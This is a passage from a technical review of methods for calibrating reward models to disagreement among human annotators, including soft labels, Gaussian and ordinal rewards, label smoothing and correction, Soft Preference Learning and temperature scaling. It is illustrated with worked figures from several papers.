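The researchers tested whether the smaller margins were also more accurate by computing Brier scores on PPE-P, a benchmark of human votes between chatbot responses. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. For models with 1 billion parameters, soft labels lowered the score from 0.288 to 0.248 with MultiPref, from 0.291 to 0.276 with HelpSteer3 and from 0.310 to 0.262 with PersonalLLM, but made no difference with HelpSteer2. A model that scores above 0.25 would have done better with predictions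 closer to 50%, so three of the four majority-label models and two of the four soft-label models were overconfident. For models with 8 billion parameters, soft labels improved the score with MultiPref (0.275 to 0.234) but worsened it with HelpSteer2 (0.235 to 0.248). The researchers discarded pairs with exactly even votes, so neither kind of model trained on them.

A soft label can't show why a preference is weak. The best margin is 0 if everyone finds the two condolence notes equally good, but also if half the annotators love the short note and dislike the warm one while the other half feel the reverse. In the first case a policy can write either note, but in the second it might do better to ask the user. The labels can merge indifference and disagreement even before training. Fang and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each side, so two votes for A and two ties give a soft label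 of 0.75, the same as three votes for A and one for B.

### Rewards with a spread

A distributional reward model can represent the difference because it predicts a spread of scores for each response. In the Gaussian version, an annotator's score for a response comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the scores for A and B are independent, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

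P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Equal means with small standard deviations describe indifference, and equal means with large ones describe strong disagreement. Both give 50%.

Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on which response each annotator preferred and how strongly, including ties. Under their rule, an annotator calls a tie if the two scores differ by less than 0.5, has a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and has a significant preference beyond that. Suppose the average difference is zero. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the rule predicts ties from 68% of annotators and significant preferences from fewer than 1%. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts ties from 20% and significant preferences from 45%. Annotators forced to pick a winner would split evenly in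 both cases, so the ties and strengths of preference are needed to distinguish them.

Their model also accounts for annotators giving similar scores to similar responses. During training, it treats the scores for A and B as more strongly correlated when more annotators call the pair a tie.

For HelpSteer2, the researchers also trained a classifier to predict the share of annotators who would give each rating from 1 to 5. It flags a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

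They again used AUROC to measure how well the models separated split pairs from agreed ones, where guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, the Gaussian model scored 0.615 and a Bradley–Terry model trained on aggregated labels scored 0.458. On HelpSteer2, the classifier scored 0.648, the Gaussian model 0.582, and a Bradley–Terry model trained on all labels 0.489. The Gaussian model predicted annotators' choices as accurately as the Bradley–Terry models did, and the classifier was only slightly less accurate.

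An AUROC of 0.648 is useful but modest. Suppose 15% of pairs are split, and the model's divisiveness scores follow normal distributions with equal variance for split and agreed pairs. If developers flagged the 15% of pairs with the highest scores, only about 28% of the flagged pairs would be split.

An older Gaussian method, which uses only the winner of each comparison and treats the two scores as independent, did worse. Its AUROC was 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted annotators' choices with only 53% and 57% accuracy.

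### Two thresholds to fix the scale

Fang and colleagues prove that data recording only which response won can't determine the absolute size of the spread. Suppose A has a mean of 0.74, B has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The formula gives 0.74 / √2, or 0.52, which means a 70% preference for A. Doubling both means and both standard deviations gives 1.48 / (2√2), also 0.52. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation in the model by the same positive number leaves every preference probability unchanged, so collecting more of this data wouldn't reveal the right scale. The data can still show that one response has a larger spread than another.

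The fix that Fang and colleagues propose is to collect two further labels for each response, which record whether its quality reaches a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of reaching them, and z₁ and z₂ are the matching points on the standard normal curve, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂, then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and that 84% of judgements put a response above the low threshold and 16% put it above the high one. Then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so the standard deviation is 1 and the mean is 0. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 2, the shares would be 69% and 31%. The thresholds stay fixed when the scores are rescaled, so only one scale fits the observed shares. Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 also fix the scale, because doubling every score would change the predicted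 share of ties.

In their experiments, Fang and colleagues derived the threshold labels from model scores instead of asking people. They scored each response with a 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, or with one of two DeepSeek language models that rated six qualities such as accuracy and clarity. They placed the thresholds so that a quarter of the scores fell below the lower one and a quarter above the higher one. The table gives Brier scores on PPE-P for models with 1 billion parameters, with thresholds based on Skywork's scores.

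| Training data | Majority labels | Soft labels | Gaussian, no thresholds | Gaussian, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 0.288 | 0.248 | 0.246 | 0.247 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.263 | 0.241 |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.291 | 0.276 | 0.275 | 0.254 |
| PersonalLLM | 0.310 | 0.262 | 0.260 | 0.245 |

The thresholds clearly helped on three datasets and made almost no difference on MultiPref. Even the best scores are close to the 0.25 that a constant 50% prediction would score, so most of the improvement over majority labels came from removing overconfidence.

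On RewardBench, the thresholds sometimes raised accuracy a great deal. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref went from 48.1% to 67.0% with Skywork's scores. But Skywork itself scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so the threshold labels also contain information from a strong model about which responses are good. The experiments did not include a Bradley–Terry model trained with the same extra scores, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from fixing the scale.

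The proof also assumes that the threshold labels reflect the same spread of judgements as the votes. This was true in a simulation, where the method recovered the correct standard deviations. In the real experiments, each response had a single score from one automatic judge, which contains no disagreement between people. The learned spread may therefore partly measure how hard that judge's score is to predict. Without thresholds, the predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated. Adding thresholds weakened the correlation, which shows that the model had separated the two quantities, but not that its spread matches how much people disagree.

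### Several reward functions instead of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents disagreement with several weighted reward functions, each of which scores one response in every pair higher than the other. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. For the condolence notes, seven of ten equally weighted functions would score the shorter note higher.

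This design addresses the way policy training amplifies majority preferences. Developers would train one policy for each reward function and choose between the policies at random, according to the reward functions' weights. Each policy could almost always write the note that its own reward function scores higher, yet the system as a whole would write the shorter note about 70% of the time.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a set of about 1/ε functions can achieve an average squared error of ε. Drawing k annotators at random and giving each one a reward function shows why, since the expected squared error for a preference share p is then p(1 − p)/k. For a 70–30 split and eight functions, this is 0.026, or a typical error of 16 percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, even with one prompt and known vote shares. Many sets also fit the same shares, so the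 functions in a set need not correspond to real groups of people.

A calibrated set could include functions that make extreme judgements. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but this guarantee is weak when people disagree often. They limit outliers to half of the total weight by defining an outlier as a function that disagrees with annotators more than three times as often as the best possible function. On MultiPref, an average of 37% of annotators do not side with the majority, so even the best possible function would disagree with annotators 37% of the time. An outlier would have to disagree more than 111% of the time, so no function could count as one.

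The researchers trained the functions one at a time. The first learned from the soft labels, and each later one learned from the errors that remained. They trained eight functions for each of four datasets, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Two to four functions were enough to predict vote shares on new prompts better than any single function that always picks the majority's favourite with certainty. The gains tapered off at about six functions.

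A baseline that predicts with complete certainty is easy to beat. On a 70–30 pair, its squared error is 0.09, while a constant 50% prediction has an error of 0.04. The constant prediction does better whenever the majority is smaller than 75%. A single Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels can predict 70% and have no error on that pair. Comparing the method with such a model would be a harder test of its calibration, though it would not remove the need for separate policies.

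### Strength of preference and full rating distributions

Annotators can also say how much better one response is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* uses seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and models them with cut-offs on the reward margin m:

P(rating at or below level k) = σ(ζ_k − m)

Here σ is the logistic function, and ζ_k is the cut-off between level k and the next. Training fits the six cut-offs together with the rewards. Earlier methods set such values by hand, for example by treating "significantly better" as a soft label of 0.95.

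The new model made 35% fewer errors on RewardBench than a standard Bradley–Terry model trained on HelpSteer2. When it was wrong, its average margin was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for the Bradley–Terry model. For a Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 3.83 means 98% confidence in the wrong response. All the models were trained for eight passes over the data, which gives Bradley–Terry margins time to grow.

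The fall of 87% may overstate the gain in calibration. The loss includes a penalty that keeps the cut-offs, and therefore the rewards, from growing without limit, so margins on correct answers may also have shrunk. Predicting the annotators' ratings of new pairs is a better test. The new model's predictions were within one level of the annotators' ratings on 72.5% of 448 test pairs, compared with at most 48.7% when cut-offs were fitted to finished reward models.

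Ordinal labels help if annotators differ in how freely they use strong ratings. When the researchers shifted every training label by one level, accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, because the learned cut-offs adjusted for the shift. However, a label for strength of preference doesn't show whether annotators agreed. If three annotators rate a pair +3, +3 and −3 and the dataset records the average, the label is +1, the same as if all three had weakly preferred the same response.

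Training on the full distribution of ratings avoids this loss. *Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares this approach with averaging the ratings or converting them to a few classes. Training on the full distribution improved calibration on several subjective tasks without lowering predictive performance, and it reduced the need for later correction. Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to response quality, and the resulting classifier had the highest AUROC of their models.

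### Better calibration without better accuracy

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested whether keeping disagreement also makes a model more accurate on contested items. The researchers used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts in which three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained three versions of BERT, a small language model: one on majority labels, one on soft labels, and one with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. For the third version, they averaged the predictions from the separate outputs. They paid special attention to boundary posts, where annotators disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

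| Measure | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on all disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on boundary posts | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence when wrong on boundary posts | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Confidence in wrong answers fell, but accuracy on disputed posts did not improve, and with separate annotators it got worse. Confidence when wrong only partly measures calibration, because a model that was less sure of everything would also improve on it. If the majority-label model was at least as confident when it was right as when it was wrong, its average confidence on boundary posts was at least 71%. Its accuracy there was 59.5%, so it was overconfident by more than 11 points. Under the same assumption, the soft-label model was overconfident by at least about 4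 points.

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training can't recover what majority voting discards. But part of the accuracy gap is unavoidable, because they scored accuracy against the majority vote of three annotators. If people split 60 to 40 between two labels, the more popular label wins only 60% of two-to-one votes. A model that always predicted the more popular label would therefore be right on 60% of these posts, about the same as the first two models on the boundary. Scoring the predicted probabilities against the vote shares would be a fairer test of soft labels.

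Annotators had also highlighted the words that justified their label. In 73% of the boundary cases where two annotators chose different labels, their highlighted words overlapped substantially. This suggests that many of them relied on the same evidence but placed the boundary between labels differently, although it doesn't rule out careless choices.

### Annotators and costs

Soft labels need several votes on each pair, and small panels estimate the true share poorly. Halpern and colleagues show that when the true share is p and n annotators supply the test label, even a perfect model has an apparent squared error of p(1 − p)/n. For a 70–30 split, the panel's share typically misses the true one by 23 percentage points with four annotators, 14 with ten and 9 with 25. The human datasets in their experiments average between 3.5 and 7.6 annotators per pair. The extra error is the same for every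 model on average, so researchers can still compare models, but they can't tell how close the best one is to the true shares.

For training, it may be better to spread a fixed number of labels over more pairs than to collect several labels for each pair. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models to judge pairs of responses with a budget of 50,000 labels. They trained one version on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, using supervised training, and another on 50,000 pairs with one label each, using reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score. On new pairs, the average squared error against vote shares was 0.097 for the first version and 0.076 for the second with Gemma-2-9B as the base model, and 0.114 and 0.089 with Qwen-2.5-7B.

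The result cannot be attributed to the number of labels per pair alone, because the training methods also differed. When the researchers used a reward based on log loss instead, the single-label version's error rose to 0.093 for Gemma and 0.119 for Qwen, the latter slightly worse than Qwen's result with ten labels. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen characters, whose disagreements may be more predictable than people's. Split votes on a pair limit the margin of a reward model that memorises its training data.

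Letting annotators express doubt also gets more information from each one. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), annotators could select several labels for an image, and one scoring scheme gave "unsure" half the weight of "yes".

The methods also differ in what they add to training and in how far researchers have tested them on policies:

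| Method | Labels needed | Extra cost | Test on policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Several votes per pair | None in training | Best-of-n and PPO |
| Gaussian rewards with ties and strengths | Several graded votes per pair | A second output | None |
| Gaussian rewards with two thresholds | Several votes per pair, two labels per response | A second output, scoring of responses | Best-of-n and PPO |
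| Pairwise calibrated rewards | Several votes per pair | One reward model and one policy per function | Rankings of sampled responses only |
| Ordinal rewards | One graded label per pair | A few cut-offs | None |

In Fang and colleagues' tests with the 1-billion-parameter model, using half the usual number of threshold labels still outperformed nearly all the other methods.

### Do the gains reach the policy?

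Fang and colleagues used reward models trained on MultiPref to optimise a language model with 1 billion parameters, and scored the results with a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model. In best-of-n sampling with up to 64 responses, soft labels, majority labels and the Gaussian model without thresholds performed about equally well. In PPO, the policies trained with majority labels and with the Gaussian model without thresholds soon got worse. Adding thresholds to the Gaussian model gave the best results in best-of-n sampling and kept PPO stable.

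This pattern fits the theory of policy optimisation, in which the size of the margins matters for PPO but not for best-of-n. All the PPO runs used the same KL penalty (β = 0.02). Soft labels may therefore have helped only because their smaller margins made the optimisation weaker, in which case a larger β might have helped the majority-label model just as much.

Developers can also use the predicted spread to score responses. Fang and colleagues replaced the mean score with a low quantile, μ + zσ with a negative z, which improved the quality of best-of-n responses. At the 10% quantile, z is −1.28, so a note with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 scores −0.28, while one with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 0.24. The rule ranks the second note higher because few people dislike it, but it can also exclude a response that a minority loves. The experiment could not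 measure this loss because the 13-billion-parameter model gives each response a single score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also lowers rewards where annotators' judgements vary more, and notes that preference-learning methods typically ignore this uncertainty once the reward model is trained.

Halpern and colleagues had each reward function rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, instead of training policies, and found that the rankings differed. The policies can differ only if the rankings do, but the rankings could also differ because of errors in the individual reward functions.

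Developers can also train the policy itself to describe disagreement. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, trained language models to list the beliefs people might hold about a question, estimate how common each belief is, and predict how its holders would answer. On OpinionQA, a set of survey questions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between predicted and actual answer shares was 0.020 with their method and 0.035 with the best alternative (zero means the distributions are identical). These are predictions about other people's answers, so the result does not show that the model's responses to ordinary requests became more varied. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for learning each user's preferences instead.

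The belief-listing method relies on information about the annotators, such as their demographic group, to distinguish two opposed groups from a population in which everyone is torn. If the two beliefs are equally common in every recorded group, a single undecided belief fits the data just as well. The training reward includes a penalty for each extra belief, so the description in which everyone is torn scores higher, even if half the people are firmly on each side.

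## Trials of softer targets, weaker optimisation and recalibration

Most public preference datasets have only one label per pair, so developers usually can't train on soft labels from several annotators. They can still change how the reward model learns from the labels, optimise the policy less strongly, or correct a finished model's probabilities.

### Smoothing every label by the same amount

Label smoothing moves a small, fixed share ε of each hard label to the losing response. If m is the margin of the recorded winner over the loser, the loss becomes

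−(1 − ε) ln σ(m) − ε ln(1 − σ(m))

With softened labels, the loss is lowest at a margin of m = ln((1 − ε) / ε). If ε = 0.1, the best margin is 2.20, so a reward model that memorises every pair gives each recorded winner a 90% chance, however long training lasts. With hard labels, the same model would approach 100%.

Smoothing therefore limits the overconfidence that memorisation causes, but it applies the same limit to every pair. With ε = 0.1, a model that memorises its labels gives the recorded winner 90%, whether 99% of people would have chosen it or only 55%. If the model learns what similar pairs have in common, smoothing changes a preference p into ε + (1 − 2ε)p, the same formula as for random flips at rate ε. A 70% preference then becomes 66% and a 99% preference becomes 89%, so a model that was already calibrated becomes underconfident, most of all on the clearest pairs. Smoothing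 also offsets only part of the distortion from majority votes. A panel of 25 turns a 70% preference into 98%, and smoothing lowers that to 88%.

A finite margin also means that the KL penalty β again affects the final policy in DPO, but only slightly. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both responses equal probability, the optimal policy would still produce the losing response only once in 3.5 billion attempts.

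### Flipping labels that ten models contradict

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to find the wrong labels in HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the dataset, with the pairs in a different random order each time, and averaged the ten margins for each pair. For about 25% of the pairs the result was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even after training on the label.

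To check whether these labels were wrong, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel held-out pairs. Its labels matched the human labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average margins, 54.4% of pairs with average margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest.

They then sorted the training pairs by average margin, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group. Models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than guessing on validation pairs, and flipping the labels in those groups made the models much more accurate. For the model trained on the highest group, training loss quickly fell to zero while validation loss rose, and label smoothing reduced this overfitting.

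Wang and colleagues compared standard training on the full dataset with versions that flipped or smoothed the doubtful labels. On validation pairs labelled by GPT-4, the corrected versions were more stable and better overall. On the original human labels, standard training did better, with accuracy peaking at about 4,500 steps and then declining. They interpret this advantage as overfitting to noise. But random errors in training labels can't help a model predict random errors in other labels. If standard training matched the human validation labels better, it had probably learned a systematic pattern in the annotators' choices that GPT-4's labels lack, which could be a bias or a real preference.

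Flipping labels can erase real preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer a short condolence note to a warm one, and each pair is labelled by one person. Reward models that learn this preference will give the short note a positive margin in every pair, so the 30% of labels that favour the warm note will all look wrong. Flipping them turns a 70–30 split into a unanimous one. The method works like a majority vote across similar pairs, which corrects careless clicks but makes the model overconfident where people disagree.

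The corrections did make policy training more stable. In PPO without a KL penalty, the policy diverged steadily from the reference policy with the corrected reward models, but quickly and erratically late in training with the standard one. GPT-4-turbo, acting as judge, rated the policies trained with the corrected models as clearly less harmful and somewhat more helpful.

### Letting the model soften its own labels

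Iterative data smoothing, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose against overfitting to rare comparisons, adjusts each label separately. It starts with the recorded hard labels and repeats two steps:

1. Train the reward model for one pass on the current labels.
2. Replace each label with (1 − w) × the current label + w × the model's predicted probability.

In the language-model experiments, w was 0.7. Suppose that after the first pass, the model gives the recorded winner of one pair a 90% chance. The new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.93. If the model gives the recorded winner of another pair only 40%, because similar pairs went the other way, the new label is 0.58. If the prediction is still 40% after the next pass, the label falls to 0.45, which favours the recorded loser. The method therefore softens labels most where they conflict with what the model has learned from other pairs,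 and can gradually reverse them.

Zhu and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which each pair has its own margin. If a pair has many comparisons, its margin approaches the true log-odds before the labels have moved far, whereas if it has few, the labels soften before the margin has grown much. When a pair has votes on both sides, the only fixed point of their equations is a prediction of 50%, so training must still stop before predictions reach it.

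A pair with one label behaves differently. The same equations then settle where

σ(m) + k × m = 1

and k is the speed at which labels change divided by the speed at which the margin changes. With k = 0.1, the model ends up giving the recorded winner 84%, and with k = 0.01, 97%. For an isolated pair, the method thus limits confidence much as uniform smoothing does, without regard to how many people would agree with the label. It can treat clear and contested pairs differently only if the model learns from similar pairs.

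The researchers also tried iterative smoothing in the language-model experiment where standard training overfitted after one or two passes. The labels came from a larger, 6-billion-parameter reward model. With smoothing, the test loss kept falling until it levelled off. Part of this stability may come from a separate safeguard, which restored the best checkpoint at the end of each pass.

The policy test is more convincing because both methods used the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss, so standard training had the benefit of early stopping. In PPO, the policy trained with the standard reward model started to lose true reward after a few thousand steps, while the one trained with the iteratively smoothed reward model kept improving. The labels varied only by chance around the larger model's preferences, so the test shows that the method helps with random variation, but not that it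 can correct mistakes many annotators share.

### Errors that depend on the item

Errors that are more common on difficult items can change which response gets the most labels, unlike random flips at a fixed rate below 50%. Suppose careful judges would always choose A, but annotators make mistakes on 5% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones. If easy and hard pairs are equally common, the overall error rate is 30%, but most labels on the hard pairs are for B. Smoothing all the labels equally would make the model less confident about B on those pairs, but it would still choose B.

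The method in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, called SelectiveRM, leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar items. It is based on optimal transport, the mathematics of matching two collections at the lowest total cost. Each item is a single response with a score, and the cost of matching the label of item i with the model's prediction for item j is

squared distance between the two texts' embeddings + loss between label i and prediction j

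The method compares texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. A match has a low mismatch score only if the texts are similar and the label agrees with the prediction. In each training step, the method matches a fraction κ of the data so that the total mismatch is as low as possible, and the model learns only from those matches. In the experiments, the best κ was roughly one minus the error rate.

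The paper also estimates how many labels are wrong in five public datasets, using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels conflicting with a classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share of labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI models | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

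Cleanlab can also flag a sincere minority opinion, so these figures are not error rates. The data format may also explain part of the range. The estimate for HH-RLHF covers 321,600 items, exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, which suggests that each response was labelled separately as good or bad. A good response that lost to a better one would then look mislabelled even if the annotator made no mistake. Wang and colleagues' ten reward models contradicted only about 25% of the labels in the same dataset.

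To test SelectiveRM, the researchers took the three datasets with the fewest flagged labels, flipped some training labels, and trained small networks on embeddings from an existing reward model. Compared with standard training, SelectiveRM lowered the squared error on unflipped test labels from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best of 15 rival methods achieved most of the same improvement, with errors of 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. Leaving items out reduced the error more than comparing texts did. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the error was 0.072 when the method compared texts but had to match every item, and 0.062 when it could leave items out but ignored the texts.

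SelectiveRM also improved the policy trained with it. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, with GRPO, and another AI model rated the safety of its responses. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the safety score was 0.745 with SelectiveRM, compared with 0.727 with the standard reward model.

Every flipped label in these tests was an error, so leaving it out could only help. But in a group of similar notes where 30% of labels reflect a minority taste, SelectiveRM with κ = 0.7 could discard all of those labels and learn a unanimous preference. According to the paper, the method assumes that correct labels are more consistent among similar items than wrong ones. Shared mistakes violate this assumption. In the example where 55% of the labels on hard pairs are wrong, the correct labels would be the less consistent ones.

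### Separating variety from the pull towards the reference policy

Even a perfectly calibrated reward model can lead to a nearly certain policy, so better labels can't solve the whole problem. Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, changes the policy's objective instead. It gives separate weights to the two parts of the KL penalty, the bonus for varied output (entropy) and the pull towards the reference policy (cross-entropy):

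average reward + α × entropy(policy) − β × cross-entropy(policy, reference policy)

Standard training is the case α = β. For two possible responses, the optimal policy is

π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)]^(β/α) × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/α)

where p is the share of people who prefer A. With β = 0.1 and a 70% preference for A, raising α has these effects:

| α | Policy's probability of writing A, even reference policy | Same, if the reference policy writes B nine times as often |
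|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 99.98% | 99.8% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 95.8% |
| 0.4 | 89% | 83% |
| 1 | 70% | 65% |

Raising β to 1 in standard training would also remove the exponent on the preference odds, but it would keep the reference policy's full bias. In the second case, the policy would then write A only 21% of the time.

Soft Preference Learning resembles temperature scaling of whole responses. It flattens the distribution over complete responses but keeps their ranking by probability. Ordinary sampling temperature flattens the distribution over each next word separately, so unlikely words can accumulate until the text stops making sense.

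Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with ratios of α to β from 1 to 11. They plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity. In all nine combinations, the method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher sampling temperature, and in six it also beat DPO with more elaborate sampling methods. Quality still fell at high ratios, and the best results came from settings between standard training and α = 1. They offer label noise as one explanation.

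The calibration experiment trained another version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU and TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. DPO made the model worse calibrated than it was before training. Raising α reduced the calibration error, eventually to below the starting model's level, and ratios slightly above 1 also gave higher accuracy than DPO. However, these answers are single letters, so ordinary temperature scaling could have softened the probabilities without retraining. Scaling complete responses has an advantage only for longer text.

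Extra variety also helped with difficult maths. On the hardest questions in GSM8K, the method beat standard DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts per question, and beat DPO with a higher sampling temperature by 4%. On easy and medium questions, standard DPO did best.

Soft Preference Learning corrects the policy's exaggeration of majority preferences but not errors in the reward model's estimates of those preferences. If training on majority votes by panels of 25 has led the reward model to estimate that 98% of people prefer A, a policy with α = 1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability will write A 98% of the time. In the DPO version, the loss for a pair with a single label still keeps falling as the margin grows, so a higher α only slows the policy's approach to certainty.

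### Temperature scaling and the choice of labels

Developers can correct a finished reward model's probabilities without retraining it. Temperature scaling divides every margin m by the same number T, chosen to minimise the log loss on held-out labels, so the prediction becomes σ(m / T). This doesn't change which response scores higher, but a T above 1 makes the model less confident.

The best T depends on whether developers fit it to majority votes or individual votes. Suppose a model gives A a margin of 2, which is a probability of 88%, on pairs where 70% of people prefer A. If the held-out labels are majority votes from large panels, A almost always wins, and the loss keeps falling as T shrinks and the prediction approaches 100%. If they are individual votes, the loss is lowest at T = 2.36, where the prediction is 70%. Tao and colleagues prove that contested items lower the fitted T in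 this way whenever the labels are majority votes. Items where the model picks the wrong answer raise it, so the fitted value balances the two effects. In their toy problem with one ambiguous cluster, T was 0.62, which made an overconfident network even more confident.

They tested the correction on four datasets. CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI have real annotators' votes. For ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST, which contain images of skin conditions, they simulated doctors' votes. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of one network per dataset, measured against individual annotators' labels.

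| Dataset | No correction | T fitted to majority labels | T fitted to one random label per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 5.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| ChaosNLI | 27.8% | 10.6% | 2.8% |
| ISIC 2019 | 25.9% | 18.7% | 10.1% |
| DermaMNIST | 34.6% | 22.3% | 5.1% |

Fitting the temperature T to one randomly chosen annotation per item worked as well as fitting it to the full set of votes, to within 0.6 percentage points in all eight tests. A single vote is unreliable for any one item, but T is one number fitted to thousands of items, so the errors average out. On CIFAR-10H, about 250 items were enough. A more flexible correction fitted to majority labels had a higher ECE than temperature scaling in seven of the eight tests, so the problem was the labels rather than the simplicity of the method.

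Preference datasets with one annotator per pair already have the right kind of held-out labels for fitting T, if the annotators are a fair sample of the population. If a dataset has only majority labels, developers can smooth them before fitting T, but a fixed amount of smoothing is unreliable. In a separate comparison, ε = 0.1 lowered the ECE on ChaosNLI from 10.6% to 6.5% but raised it from 3.9% to 7.4% on CIFAR-10H, where people disagree less. Tao and colleagues got better results by setting ε to the average probability the model gave to labels other than the majority label, which lowered the ECE to 4.2% on ChaosNLI and 1.5% on CIFAR-10H. This works only if that probability roughly matches how often people disagree. For one network on ISIC 2019 it did not, and the ECE fell only from 17.0% to 15.5%.

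These experiments used classifiers rather than reward models. Temperature scaling can also be fitted to a reward model's margins, but a single temperature T can't undo the effect of majority voting on every pair. With panels of 25 annotators, a T of 4.8 restores the prediction for a 70% preference to 70%, but leaves the prediction for a 90% preference at 96%. In policy training, temperature scaling weakens optimisation only if β stays the same, because dividing every margin by T has the same effect as multiplying β by T.

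### How much of the benefit requires retraining

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) compares these corrections with training on the annotators' votes. Its main dataset has 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram, which five annotators rated as mild, moderate or severe. All five agreed on only 4.1%. The researchers trained a small language model on the majority labels, then measured how close its predictions came to the vote shares as they added corrections.

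In a simulation with five votes per comment, even a model that predicted the true shares exactly had a Brier score of 0.069. The last column therefore shows how much of the gap between the uncorrected model's score and 0.069 each version closed.

| Version | Brier score | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels, no correction | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
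| 12-parameter correction, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| 12-parameter correction, fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Retrained on vote shares, then corrected the same way | 0.137 | 70% |

Retraining added only 3 percentage points to the improvement from correction. In a test, the 12-parameter correction did as well with one label per comment as with all five (0.146 in both cases), which supports Tao and colleagues' result on a different task.

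Training with label smoothing (ε = 0.1) instead of hard labels lowered the uncorrected Brier score from 0.294 to 0.271. After the 12-parameter correction, the scores were 0.143 and 0.144, so smoothing had almost no benefit beyond the correction.

The results were less uniform on two other datasets. For irony in online posts, temperature scaling achieved 63% of the possible improvement and retraining 67%. For abuse directed at chatbots, the figures were 27% and 32%. Bisharat and colleagues conclude that correction provides most of the recoverable benefit. This is true relative to the methods they tried, but on the abuse dataset no method achieved even a third of the possible improvement. Some of the rest may be impossible for any model that sees only the text.

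Matching vote shares on average also hides differences between groups. In the irony dataset, men's and women's majority verdicts differed on 26% of items. Training on vote shares brought predictions slightly closer to both groups' votes than correcting a majority-trained model did, but both models matched men's votes better, by about the same amount. A model that gives one set of probabilities per item can't match both groups when they disagree.

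Neither correction nor retraining helped much in finding the comments that divide people. The model's uncertainty identified contested Instagram comments with an AUROC of only 0.54, and correction left it near chance. Temperature scaling can't improve the equivalent AUROC for a reward model. Dividing every margin by the same number doesn't change how the pairs rank by confidence, so a model that is as confident about split pairs as about unanimous ones will remain so.
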